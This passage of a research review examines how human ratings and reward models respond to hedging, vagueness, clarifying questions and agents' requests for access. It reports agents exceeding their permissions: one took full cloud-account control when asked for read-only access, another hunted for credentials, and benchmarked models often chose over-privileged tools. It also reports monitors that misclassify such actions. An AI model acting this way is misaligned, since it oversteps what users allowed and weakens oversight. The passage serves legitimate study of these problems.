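To find out how users felt about such exchanges, Sharma and colleagues examined a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk received a larger share of thumbs up than average, whether the risk involved distorted beliefs, moral judgements or personal decisions, and this held across subjects. At least when they gave the rating, users did not seem to mind that an assistant had decided for them.

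This result doesn't quite show that people prefer being told what to do, because a user who asks for a ready-made message and gets one has a reason to be pleased. Nobody knows how the same user would have rated a reply that left the decision to them. People who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their result may reflect a real wish to defer to someone else, which isn't always unhealthy.

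Ratings were well below average when the conversation showed that the user had acted against their own values or adopted a judgement that wasn't theirs. Some had sent a message the assistant wrote and immediately regretted it. But the researchers identified many of these cases by the user's regret, so low ratings were almost guaranteed. Users who had come to believe something false still gave above-average ratings, presumably because they hadn't found out it was false.

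A thumbs up records how a user felt about advice when they received it, before they could learn what it led to. If users would later wish they had been left more room to decide, immediate ratings will undervalue answers that leave it.

People may still want to make the final decision. *Why Bother Me Again?* describes a study by Adam and colleagues in which people reading about hypothetical situations were more willing to accept an AI's help if they kept final approval. This is consistent with Claude users' enthusiasm for ready-made messages, since the user still decides whether to send them. Keeping a veto takes the user almost no effort, whereas a reply of "only you can decide" leaves them with all the work they had hoped to avoid.

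*HumanAgencyBench* (2025) uses language models to write user requests and to score assistants' replies on six behaviours, including whether the assistant leaves important decisions to the user. Support for users' control over their own choices was low to moderate and varied considerably between developers. Anthropic's models gave the most support overall but did worst at avoiding manipulation of users' values. The researchers found no consistent link between these behaviours and training methods such as RLHF. The benchmark doesn't measure which answers users prefer, but its results count against the idea that human feedback reliably produces assistants that keep their users' options open.

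### Rules that raters follow

Paid annotators often work from written instructions, so a preference in their data may be the developer's rather than their own. If a user asks whether the minimum wage should rise, annotators told to treat evasion as a fault will pick the answer that reaches a conclusion, while those told that answers must be neutral on politics will pick the one that doesn't. The dataset records only which answer was chosen, so an observer could mistake the effect of either instruction for the annotators' own preference.

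Researchers have written rules that favor committing to an answer and rules that favor holding back. Hosking and colleagues told annotators to mark it as an error if a chatbot offered opinions as though it were a person, or if it refused a reasonable request. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026), the instructions for judging political answers reward a "genuine evaluative conclusion" to discourage "fence-sitting". They separately score how far the answer leans to the left or right.

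*ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) uses a more discriminating rule that compares an answer's confidence with its correctness. It rates answers that are correct and confident, or that specify where they may be wrong, above answers that contain small mistakes and express only general unease. Such a rule would reward useful hedges and penalise empty ones, but only if the rater knows the right answer, and Hosking and colleagues' raters often missed errors.

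The instructions in these last two cases were for AI judges, which may follow rules more literally than people do. Human raters follow instructions imperfectly, as the contractors who rated Atari clips did. Rewording the question also had little effect in the delivery-van experiments.

With political answers, however, the exact question put to raters matters. For the same answers, Stray and colleagues also asked participants how far they agreed that "This AI response is fair". Balanced answers scored at most 2% lower on average than answers on the participant's own side, a much smaller drop than the modest one in approval.

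Instructions may also explain part of the small bias against doubt that Zhou and colleagues found, since their four datasets came from separate projects whose instructions to raters may have differed. Chatbot Arena's visitors and Prolific's participants were freer to judge as they liked, and they also leaned against hedging, so instructions probably don't fully explain the bias. To measure the effect of instructions, a developer could give the same pairs of answers to annotators with the usual instructions, annotators with the opposite instructions, and users with none.

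### A different answer for each kind of question

The preference varies with the type of question, so an average over all questions would depend mainly on which ones people asked. On factual questions, raters slightly prefer answers without hedges, even though accurate hedges help them. On personal matters, they seem to like tactful wording, and they give high ratings to assistants that make decisions for them. On political questions, most people prefer to hear their own side, but they rate balanced answers only slightly lower, and balanced answers do best when opposing groups rate the same answers.

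Human ratings therefore support the hypothesis most strongly on political questions, where leaving the matter open does the least harm. But a system trained on such ratings might also leave open questions that have an answer, and treat a drug's safe dose as a matter of opinion. This depends partly on whether the reward model learns when balance is appropriate or simply learns to score noncommittal answers highly.

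## Do reward models favour vague answers more than people do?

Developers fit a reward model to raters' choices, but the model can still give high scores to answers that people would reject. This seems to happen with vague answers. A vague answer about exercise might say that exercise helps with weight, supports health and improves well-being. A specific answer might explain that exercise reduces the fat around the organs, which lowers the risk of diabetes. The vague answer's claims are so broad that they are hard to get wrong, but it contains no hedge. Raters' mild dislike of "I'm not sure" is therefore weak evidence of how they, or reward models, respond to vagueness.

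### Isolating vagueness

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compares reward models with people on five features of answers: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. In ordinary preference data, a vague answer may also be longer or less accurate than the one it is compared with, so the researchers made pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature.

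To test the effect of vagueness, the researchers had the language model GPT-4o answer a question and then rewrite its answer as a broad overview that touched on many aspects without detail. GPT-4o then rewrote the overview to be more concrete, going deeper into the most relevant aspect at about the same length. The researchers compared only the two rewrites, so both versions were exposed to the unintended changes that rewriting can introduce.

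The 100 questions were about natural language processing, the study of how computers handle language. People had written 78 of them for an earlier dataset, and the researchers generated the other 22. Scientific questions need detailed answers, so a preference for the vague version would be a clear fault.

Four openly available reward models scored the pairs. Their developers had trained all four on the same collection of comparisons, Skywork. Three commercial models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) also picked the better answer in each pair directly. Paid participants judged the pairs for the other four features. The vagueness questions required specialist knowledge, so three of the paper's authors judged those pairs by majority vote.

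The reward models scored the vague version higher in about 61% of pairs, while the human judges chose it much less often. On average, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs, which is worse than chance. The AI judges also picked vague answers more often than people did.

Choosing the vague version 61% of the time is only a mild preference. If the human judges had always picked the specific version, the reward models would have disagreed with them 61% of the time, so much of the gap comes from how clearly people disliked vagueness. The judges had also designed the test, and they often disagreed with each other. Their agreement figures imply that all three gave the same verdict on about 57% of the pairs with a clear majority, compared with 25% by chance.

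The rewriting also mixed vagueness with breadth. GPT-4o's instructions were to make the vague version sound comprehensive and to focus the specific version on one aspect. A reward model that rewarded breadth would therefore score the vague version higher, even if it didn't reward general claims themselves. It might also score a list of twelve Spanish courses higher than a single recommendation. Rewarding breadth would be closer to rewarding open options, since a list gives the reader something to choose from. But an overview with no detail gives the reader little to act on and mostly protects the system from being wrong.

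### How a weak pattern becomes a strong one

Bharadwaj and colleagues also measured how well each of the five features predicted which answer would win. The average correlation was +0.36 for a reward model and −0.12 for people. If only one of two answers has a feature, these correlations correspond to that answer winning roughly 68% of the time with the reward model and 44% with people.

The researchers examined 2,500 comparisons from the Skywork collection to find out where the reward models' preferences came from. When only one of the two answers used a list, that answer won 65.5% of the time. The equivalent figure for jargon was 54.4%.

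If only the list mattered, a 65.5% choice rate would correspond to a score gap of 0.64 under the Bradley-Terry formula. In ordinary comparisons, differences in quality can easily outweigh a gap of that size. But when two answers differ only in the list, even a small gap decides the ranking every time. The reward models in the study scored the version with a list higher in 89.5% of the isolated pairs.

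That rise from 65.5% to 89.5% need not be an error, because people who saw the isolated pairs chose the list about as often as the reward models did, and the two disagreed on only about 13% of pairs. The reward models' preference for jargon is more clearly a fault. They preferred the version with more jargon in 47.5% of the isolated pairs, compared with 20.9% for people. Raters may have picked answers with jargon because those answers were better informed, and the reward models may then have learned to reward the jargon itself.

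Neither pattern explains the result for vagueness. The correlation between vagueness and winning was about the same in the training sample as among the human judges, who disliked vague answers. Raters therefore probably did not directly teach the reward models to prefer them. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that vague statements may attract fewer penalties because they are hard to prove false. The reward models may also have learned to favour coverage from answers that were both broad and good. Some of the comparisons in Skywork also come from OffsetBias, a dataset built to correct known biases, so the collection doesn't reflect only what raters like.

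Very little data can be enough to create a preference in a reward model. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, removed every comparison containing a list from a dataset that GPT-4 had labelled. A reward model trained on the rest preferred the version with a list in 51% of pairs that differed only in that respect. The researchers then added pairs in which the version with a list always won. The figure rose to 71.5% when these pairs made up 0.14% of the data (about 100 pairs at most), 77.5% at 0.7%, and 79.5% at 1.4%.

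This was an easy case because each added pair differed only in the list, and no other comparison contradicted the preference for lists. In ordinary data, answers with lists are sometimes rejected, which should limit the effect.

Training the policy on the scores can strengthen the preference again. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF and IIA*, give a formula for the policy that best balances a high score against a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Apart from a factor for the size of the dataset, which β can absorb, it says that

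new probability of an answer ∝ starting probability × e^(score / β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. Take the score gap of about 0.2 that results when raters choose the more cautious answer 55 times in 100. If β is 0.1, a value that Zhang and colleagues used in some of their training, the odds of the cautious answer rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4. A policy that started out giving the two answers equally often would end up giving the cautious one 88% of the time. With the gap of 0.64 for lists, the odds would rise about 600-fold. Training often stops well before it reaches this optimum, so these figures show where it is heading and not what it usually produces.

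Zhang and colleagues found that policies used lists and bold type more often after training, even with the reward model that was nearly neutral about lists. The increase was larger when the reward model scored new answers as the policy learned than when it scored a fixed set produced beforehand. They explain that a policy can change its layout more easily than it can improve its content. Vagueness could spread for the same reason, since a general claim takes less knowledge than a specific one, but their experiments covered only formatting.

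### Training against vagueness

Developers can correct much of the preference for vague answers by training reward models on counterexamples. Bharadwaj and colleagues took comparisons in which neither answer was vague, had GPT-4o make the losing answer vague, and trained the reward models further on 1,000 of the resulting pairs. The share of test pairs in which the reward models preferred the vague version fell by 29.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 16.5 to 43.2), and their disagreement with people fell by 22.7 points (9.4 to 36.0). Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed.

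The researchers also trained the models against length, jargon and vagueness together. The preference rate for vague answers then fell from about 61% to 38.5%.

The vague answer loses in every added pair, so a reward model might also learn to mark down an overview when the user has asked for one. The test could not detect this because all its questions called for detail. The method also did not help with every feature. Disagreement with people rose slightly for flattery and lists, though by less than the margin of error.

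### Pooling raters who disagree

A reward model can also favour noncommittal answers because its raters disagree. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) study hidden context, which is anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't given to the reward model, most obviously the rater's identity. They prove that, with unlimited data and every pair of answers equally likely to come up, the fitted scores rank answers by Borda count, the average probability that raters choose an answer over the alternatives.

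Suppose a user asks how a town should spend a budget surplus. One answer argues for schools, one for roads and one for tax cuts, while a fourth describes all three options without choosing. A third of the raters favour each option. Each rater likes the answer arguing for their own option best, ranks the noncommittal answer second, and dislikes the other two equally.

When raters compare the noncommittal answer with the one for schools, the schools camp votes for schools and the other two camps vote for the noncommittal answer. The same happens with the other two committed answers, so the noncommittal answer wins each comparison by two to one even though it is nobody's favourite. When raters compare two committed answers, the vote is even because the remaining camp has no preference. The Bradley-Terry formula fits these results exactly if the noncommittal answer scores ln 2, or about 0.69,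 and the other three score 0.

With β at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the noncommittal answer relative to every alternative by e^(ln 2 / 0.1) = 2^10 = 1,024. A policy that initially gave this answer 1% of the time would give it about 91% of the time after training.

The result depends on how many camps there are and what they think of the noncommittal answer:

| Equal camps | Their view of the noncommittal answer | Its share of votes against each rival | Effect on its odds when β is 0.1 |
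|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Second best | 50% | No change |
| Three | Second best | 67% | Multiplied by 1,024 |
| Five | Second best | 80% | Multiplied by about 1 million |
| Three | No better than the other camps' answers | 33% | Divided by 1,024 |
| Three | Worse than every other answer | 0% | Falls as far as training allows |

Two camps produce a tie only if every rater always votes for their own side. That is unlikely, given how much Stray and colleagues' participants approved of balanced answers. Suppose raters like them chose their own side's answer over the balanced one 60% of the time, and the balanced one over the opposing side's answer 80% of the time. The balanced answer would then win 60% of its comparisons overall, and its odds would rise about 58-fold.

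A reward model that favours the noncommittal answer may serve its raters well. Suppose each camp's own answer is worth 1 to it, the other camps' answers are worth 0, and the noncommittal answer is worth 0.8. The noncommittal answer is then the best on average, since each committed answer averages only 0.33. If the noncommittal answer were worth only 0.1 to everyone, a committed answer would be better on average, but the raters would make the same choices and the reward model would learn the same scores. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover average worth from comparisons of this kind. Pooling raters' comparisons can therefore score a noncommittal answer far above its worth, even if no rater overvalues it.

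Pooling raters' preferences doesn't always favour a middle answer. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from mostly well-off students. These students would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States, so the chatbot learns to mention the grants less. If more than 60% of the raters in the town example wanted schools, the answer for schools would score higher than the noncommittal one.

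How developers ask for judgements also matters. If raters saw all four answers about the surplus at once and picked a favourite, nobody would choose the noncommittal one. But Xu and colleagues show that having raters pick a favourite from several answers causes a different problem for standard reward models. Suppose 60% of people like one kind of answer and 40% like another. If they see two answers of the popular kind and one of the other, the votes split 30%, 30% and 40%, and the reward model scores the less popular kind highest.

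Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that gives each answer a range of scores, with a wide range indicating disagreement. They tested it on data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. In one version, the text accounted for 89% of the variation in scores when the model was trained on the helpfulness data alone and 77% when trained on the harmlessness data alone, but only 53% when trained on both. A developer could use such a drop to find questions on which a single score is misleading.

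They also suggest judging each answer by the low end of its range. On prompts designed to defeat safety training, this reduced how often the reward model preferred a harmful reply to a safe one from 30.5% to 20.3% in one version and from 32.1% to 13.4% in another. But in the town example, this method would favour the noncommittal answer even more, because two camps dislike each committed answer and nobody strongly dislikes the noncommittal one.

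### Reward for sounding certain

Human raters tend to miss errors in assertive answers, and reward models also seem to favour stated confidence. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) showed reward models two copies of the same answer, one ending with a stated confidence of 7 to 10 out of 10 and the other with 0 to 3. The models consistently scored the confident copy higher, whether the test's creators considered the answer good or bad. When the researchers attached high confidence to bad answers and low confidence to good ones, the models chose the bad answers much more often.

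It makes sense to prefer confidence when the answer is good, so only the result for bad answers shows a fault. The test is also somewhat artificial. Preference data rarely contain numerical confidence levels, and a reward model might treat "Confidence: 2" as a poor grade for the answer, even though Leng and colleagues explained the scale.

They also compared two language models before and after preference training. When asked how confident they were in their answers to common-sense questions, the trained models gave mostly high numbers, while the earlier versions used more of the scale. To correct this, the researchers taught a reward model to prefer high confidence on winning answers and low confidence on losing ones. For one model, training with this reward model reduced the mismatch between confidence and accuracy on school mathematics problems by 6.44 points compared with ordinary training,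 and raised accuracy by 2.73 points.

These findings count against a general preference for uncommitted answers, but they are compatible with the evidence on vagueness, because an answer such as "Exercise supports health" is both vague and confident. If a reward model favours both qualities, a policy can score well by making broad claims without expressing doubt. The user then gets neither useful detail nor a warning to check the claim.

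### Tests that reward guessing

A model graded by an answer key or a program has a strong incentive to be specific. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, consider tests that give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.1, so guessing is better than abstaining. If a wrong answer lost a point, as in the game about capital cities, the same guess would have an expected score of −0.8 and abstaining would be better.

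Kalai and colleagues observe that bluffs are often specific, such as "September 30" rather than "Sometime in autumn". If a question asks for a date, the vaguer reply gets no credit even if it is true. When they asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. They recommend changing how the main tests are scored, because adding a few separate tests for false statements would leave most of the incentive to guess.

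*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) repeats the argument and lists several widely used tests that give no credit for expressing uncertainty. The same incentive applies during training if a program gives a policy a reward of 1 for a correct result and 0 for anything else, but that signal is different from human feedback. Kalai and colleagues also cite evidence that preference training has reduced some kinds of false statement, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, so it does not simply encourage bluffing.

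A policy trained on both kinds of signal could learn to give an exact date when it should admit ignorance, and a vague overview when someone asks for advice. Researchers could test for this by comparing a model's answers to factual and open-ended questions before and after each kind of training.

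## Does feedback reward asking questions, gathering information and acquiring resources?

When a request is unclear, a model can ask what the user meant instead of guessing or giving a vague overview. A clarifying question is the clearest case of keeping an option open in conversation, because it delays the answer in order to learn something. The usual way of collecting ratings seems to discourage such questions, whereas raters who overvalued open options should overrate them.

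### How a guess beats a question

Suppose people ask an assistant who won the football final, and 60% mean American football while 40% mean soccer. The assistant can name the winner of the American football final or ask which sport the user means. If each rater relies on their own reading of the request, 60% see a complete and correct answer and choose it, while the other 40% choose the question. Most raters therefore prefer the guess, although it serves only 60% of users and the question serves everyone after one more turn. If a right answer is worth 1 and an extra turn subtracts 0.1, the guess is worth 0.6 on average and the question 0.9.

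No rater has made a mistake here. Counting votes ignores how much each rater gains, as it did with the town's budget surplus. Raters who choose the guess gain 0.1, while those who choose the question gain 0.9. If there were three equally common readings, the question would win by two votes to one.

Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) note in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* that annotators usually see the conversation so far and the next reply, but not what a clarifying question would lead to. They suspect that annotators therefore prefer a complete answer that guesses what the user meant over a clarifying question, but they did not measure how often this happens.

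Their remedy is to judge a reply by what happens afterwards. They took search queries for which several annotators had recorded different answers, and treated each answer as what one simulated user wanted. A language model replied to each clarifying question as that user would, and the system then gave its final answer. They scored each reply by the share of users who ended up with the answer they expected, and ties went to the direct answer. In the football example, the question would score 100% and the guess 60%. Averaging is essential because users who meant American football get the right answer either way. If each user voted instead, and ties still went to the direct answer, the guess would win.

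The table shows F1 scores on 1,960 test questions. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and rises when a system gives more of the expected answers and fewer unexpected ones.

| System | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers at once | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, trained only on examples | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks, then trained on scores from a single-turn reward model | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
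| Always asks, then trained on outcomes | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Chooses whether to ask, trained on outcomes | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

Training on outcomes beat training on the reward model's scores by 4.4 to 5.6 points. Both methods only ranked questions against each other, so the comparison shows that a reward model built from single-turn preferences is poor at recognising a useful question, but not whether it prefers guesses to questions. The systems that could choose whether to ask a question did so about 60% of the time. They did better than those that always answered but worse than the best of those that always asked, so they hadn't learned very well when a question was worth the extra turn.

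### Preference training and checking for understanding

Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) provide more direct evidence in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*. They searched UltraFeedback, the dataset that GPT-4 labelled, for answers containing any kind of question. Questions appeared in 13.77% of the preferred answers and 18.35% of the rejected ones, so answers with a question were preferred about 43% of the time.

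They then trained the language model Mistral 7B on these labels and had it play the supporter in conversations with people in distress. The longer it trained, the less it matched human supporters in when it asked a follow-up question, clarified something or acknowledged what the person had said (correlations with training time between −0.70 and −0.89). Follow-up questions fell from 20.0% to 16.0% of its replies and clarifying questions rose from 0.5% to 0.9%, but neither change clearly exceeded the margin of error. The rates for human supporters were 27.9% and 3.1%.

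Those labels came from an AI, but the researchers also tested Llama 7B models that others had trained on a mixture of human-feedback datasets. Depending on the training method, the three behaviours became 7.0% or 12.1% less frequent on average, and agreement with the human supporters fell by 39.0% or 42.5%. This evidence comes closest to showing that human feedback itself reduces questions, but the models are small and old, and the averages include acknowledgements, which don't gather information.

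A model can also ask more questions without getting much better at choosing when to ask them. When the researchers instructed GPT-3.5 to ask questions where necessary, its follow-up questions rose from 10.8% to 42.3% of replies, well above the human rate, but its timing improved only a little.

*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025), a later study of real chat logs, found that AI assistants asked for clarification in 2% of their turns, while users clarified something in 6% of theirs. This gap may be weak evidence about training, because people playing the assistant in another dataset also asked for clarification only 2% of the time. The AI assistants differed more from those people in how often they gave more than the user had reasonably asked for, which they did in 45% of turns, compared with 5% for people. Such a reply can cover several readings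 of an unclear request, for example by recommending both a light laptop and a cheap one. If raters see only one reply, covering several readings is safer than asking which one the user meant, though it gives the user more to read.

Newer assistants may ask more questions. *Let Me Clarify* (October 2026) still described clarifying behaviour as scarce, but a month later Zheng, Zheng and colleagues wrote in *Is That Clear?* (2026) that assistants increasingly ask questions before they answer.

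### Rewarding the whole conversation

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, extended the idea of judging a reply by its consequences. For each possible reply, a language model plays the user and continues the conversation for a few turns. The reply's reward is then

reward = average over continuations of (task success + engagement − length penalty)

where an AI judge scores engagement. In one of their examples, a user asks for a program to split a text file into words. One reply makes several assumptions and provides the code, while the other asks about the details. An AI judge of immediate helpfulness preferred the code. A measure of immediate success gave both replies zero, since the code was wrong and the question contained no code. The reward for the whole conversation was much higher for the question.

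Models trained this way scored 18.5% higher on tasks than the same model instructed to ask questions. Accuracy started low, rising from 12.5% to 16.5% on hard mathematics problems. In a study of 201 people writing documents with an AI's help, the trained model raised satisfaction by 17.6% and saved 10.4% of their time compared with the original model.

The trained model also asked more unnecessary questions. On a separate test, it asked for clarification on 28% of clear questions, up from about 10% for the original model. It also did so on about 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16%. The engagement score may be partly responsible, since it rewards interaction even when the interaction doesn't help. But each reply's reward depends on how the whole conversation turns out, so a model can't collect a separate reward for every promising step.

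If people judged whole conversations, they might give an assistant too much credit for asking questions. Zheng and colleagues had 180 people use an assistant for everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock and having it installed within a week. The assistant first asked half of them two questions about their preferences, then followed those preferences in its answer. It answered the others immediately, using randomly chosen preferences. In both groups, two of every three answers broke one of the stated requirements, for example by promising installation in two weeks.

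The people who had answered the assistant's questions were more satisfied with it (5.3 against 4.9 out of 7). They accepted 76% of the correct answers unchanged, compared with 61% in the other group, but they also accepted 52% of the faulty ones, compared with 39%. On average they spent 55 seconds reading an answer, while the others spent 81. They accepted 60% of faulty answers when the fault was in a part of the decision that the assistant had asked about, and 43% when it was elsewhere.

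The answers fitted people's preferences better, which justified some of the extra satisfaction but not the acceptance of more faulty answers. Being asked a question seems to reassure people about matters it didn't cover, such as the installation date, and ratings given at the end of a conversation would reward that reassurance along with the useful information. Zheng and colleagues could not separate the effect of being asked from the effect of getting a tailored answer.

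Developers can penalize questions as well as reward them. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) scores models on whole dialogues, with a penalty for each turn. K2-Think V2 often succeeded but took so many turns that its score was strongly negative, while GPT-4.1 came close to the best possible score. For software tasks, *Asking What Matters* (2026) rewarded questions that affected the outcome and that a user could realistically answer. A small model trained this way matched GPT-5 while asking 41% fewer questions.

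### Asking for permission

An agent can also put off a commitment by asking permission before acting. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners about such requests and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions.

| Kind of access or action | Response | Share of those surveyed |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | More likely to allow | 98.1% |
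| Work in an isolated environment | More likely to allow | 82.2% |
| Access with clear limits | More likely to allow | 81.3% |
| Deleting files | Less likely to allow | 69.2% |
| A request that doesn't fit the task | Less likely to allow | 67.3% |
| Access to sensitive data | Would never allow | 61.7% |
| Full control of the computer | Would never allow | 56.1% |

These answers protect the user's options and limit the agent's. One interviewee was wary of letting an agent delete anything and relied on backups to make mistakes recoverable. Raters with these attitudes would reward reversible steps and punish an agent for acquiring access beyond its task, which would discourage it from seeking resources. People also seem to like an agent that checks with them at sensible points. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhou and others (not the team that studied hedging) in which 48 participants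 preferred confirming during a task to confirming only at the end.

People's behavior is less reassuring. In the survey, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 20.6% said they approve by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably harmless, so the figure doesn't prove that users are careless. But they reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, which suggests they think harder about a plan than about a single command.

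Anthropic also commissioned an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers did coding work with an agent, and one permission prompt in each session showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic check by a language model blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was making the case for that check. The testers had no projects of their own at risk, which makes the result more relevant to human feedback, because paid annotators also have little at stake.

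*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) had people supervise an assistant through 18 actions in a simulated day of email, travel and planning. According to Salerno and colleagues, participants had explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far.

A developer who treated approvals as ratings would therefore reward nearly every request for access, whatever users thought of it. Some researchers want to learn from such decisions. Salerno and colleagues describe Hedwig, a system that uses developers' choices and comments to adjust when a coding agent asks for input. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) surveyed about 200 people to help design software that makes permission decisions for users. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue rather than stable preferences.

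Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes a study in which experienced users let the agent proceed without approving each action, but interrupted it more often when something looked unusual. These users would give little feedback on routine steps, including any small increases in access that didn't look unusual.

### Judging the result or the steps

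Suppose two agents each prepare a company's monthly billing report. The first uses read-only access to the accounts. The second obtains administrator credentials, produces an identical report and stores the credentials for later. A rater who sees only the two reports has to score them equally. Training then reinforces everything each agent did, so it rewards taking unneeded credentials as much as using read-only access. On average, this feedback neither encourages nor discourages the extra access.

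That changes if wider access sometimes lets an agent finish a report it otherwise couldn't. Suppose the first agent finishes 80% of its reports because it gives up when the read-only system is briefly unavailable, and the second finishes 95%. With a score of 1 for a finished report and 0 for a missing one, the agents average 0.80 and 0.95, so training favours the second agent's behaviour. A rater who saw the steps could object that the first agent only needed to try again, and lower the second agent's score for the credentials. A deduction of more than 0.15 would give the first agent the higher average.

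A program that checked only for a finished report would favour the second agent too. People fail to prevent the acquisition in this example, but their preference for keeping options open doesn't cause it. Storing the credentials afterwards adds no reward under either kind of feedback unless they help with a later task that also counts towards the agent's reward.

Agents at Anthropic have behaved similarly to the second agent. Someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and it chose a role with full control of the company's cloud account before the automatic check intervened. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes another agent that hit a login error and began searching files and settings for other credentials. The article attributes such behaviour to agents being overeager to solve the user's problem.

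Seeing the steps helps only if the rater examines them. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 67.0% said they look at the agent's reasoning or logs, and 52.3% said they check the result after the agent finishes. One respondent found it hard to understand what the agent had done from the final result alone. AI judges read every step but also make mistakes. Anthropic's automatic check missed 17% of 52 real cases of overeager behaviour in an earlier test. In most of the misses the company examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to.

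Judging an agent's steps also requires a standard for how much access is acceptable, because some tasks require administrator rights. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) defines how much access is enough for each task and penalises only the excess. An agent can therefore be penalised even when its final answer is correct.

### When agents take more access than they need

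*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested how often agents choose more access than they need. Each of its 544 simulated tasks came with six tools, any of which could do the job. Three had ordinary access, and three had wider powers or bypassed a safeguard. The ordinary tools returned a temporary error at first.

Six of the 11 models used a more powerful tool before trying all the ordinary ones in over 30% of tasks. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small model, but below 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5. Errors made this behavior more common. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool straight away in only 5 tasks, but switched to one in 13 tasks after trying one ordinary tool and in 35 after trying two.

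That pattern looks more like an attempt to finish the job than a preference for power. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) provide further evidence for this reading in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* They ran the same tasks on eight models and added a note to each tool's description stating its level of access and a cost from 1 to 10. In one task, an agent has to change an employee's manager, either through the normal personnel system or by writing directly to the company's database. The notes gave the first route a cost of 3 or 4 and the second a cost of 8.

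The notes reduced premature use of powerful tools by up to 19.3 percentage points, while irrelevant notes in the same format did not. If the models had been seeking authority for its own sake, clearer labels should have made it easier to find. But for most models, the notes mainly delayed the use of powerful tools until every ordinary tool had failed once, even though a second attempt would have worked. Adding an instruction to use the least access necessary helped more, raising the share of tasks completed without a powerful tool from 18.8% to 51.1% in the best case.

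These experiments didn't compare models trained with and without human feedback, so they don't show whether it contributed. They also don't involve accumulation, because a tool's powers are useful only for the current task. *FORTIS* (2026) identifies another cause, which has little to do with keeping options open. Models take the lack of an optional feature in an ordinary tool as permission to use a stronger tool that has it.

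Training a model to refuse harmful requests does not reliably reduce its use of excessive access. Yang and colleagues applied one such training method to two models. Scores for harmful behaviour fell from 67.4% to 10.5% in the first model and from 41.9% to 6.7% in the second, but use of excessive access fell only from 68.8% to 62.5% in the first and rose from 50.4% to 60.7% in the second.

Rewarding the steps worked better. The researchers gave Qwen3-8B examples of restrained behaviour, then trained it with a reward that was highest for finishing with ordinary tools, lower for moving to a powerful tool after a real effort, and lowest for using one straight away. The model's rate of excessive access fell from 64.9% to 27.0%, with little change in its general abilities. The reward came from fixed rules, so the result shows what feedback on steps can teach but doesn't establish what human raters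 would choose to reward.

People are often careless about granting access. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a finding that 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows on the software platform GitHub had more permissions than they needed. Narrowing permissions takes effort, and the excess usually causes no visible trouble. Raters who are used to excess permissions might not notice when an agent takes more access than it needs, though setting up a workflow is a different task from comparing two agents.

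### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have asked people to rate agents that do equally good work but acquire different amounts of access, money or computing power, so the effect on ratings is unknown. The closest findings conflict, since practitioners say they would refuse broad access, but testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. Neither group was choosing between two finished pieces of work, as a rater does.

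An experiment could use pairs of runs like those of the two billing agents, with identical reports and logs of equal length. Some raters would see only the reports, some would also see the logs, and some would see the logs with the unneeded credentials pointed out. If raters in the last group still chose the agent with the unneeded credentials more than half the time, they would be favouring acquisition itself. If raters rejected that agent only when the credentials were pointed out, the others would have overlooked them, and a better display of the agent's steps could fix that. Experimenters would need to repeat the comparison with agents that acquire spare money and computing time, because people who are wary of an agent with administrator rights might see a large unspent budget as prudent.

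## Do preference models favour stated wishes for options and power?

Researchers can test how a reward model scores an AI's stated wish for more access without observing an agent acquire any. Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, ran the most direct early test of this at Anthropic, which calls its reward models preference models. They gave the models pairs of replies in which only one expressed a wish for something like power, survival or more options, and recorded which scored higher.

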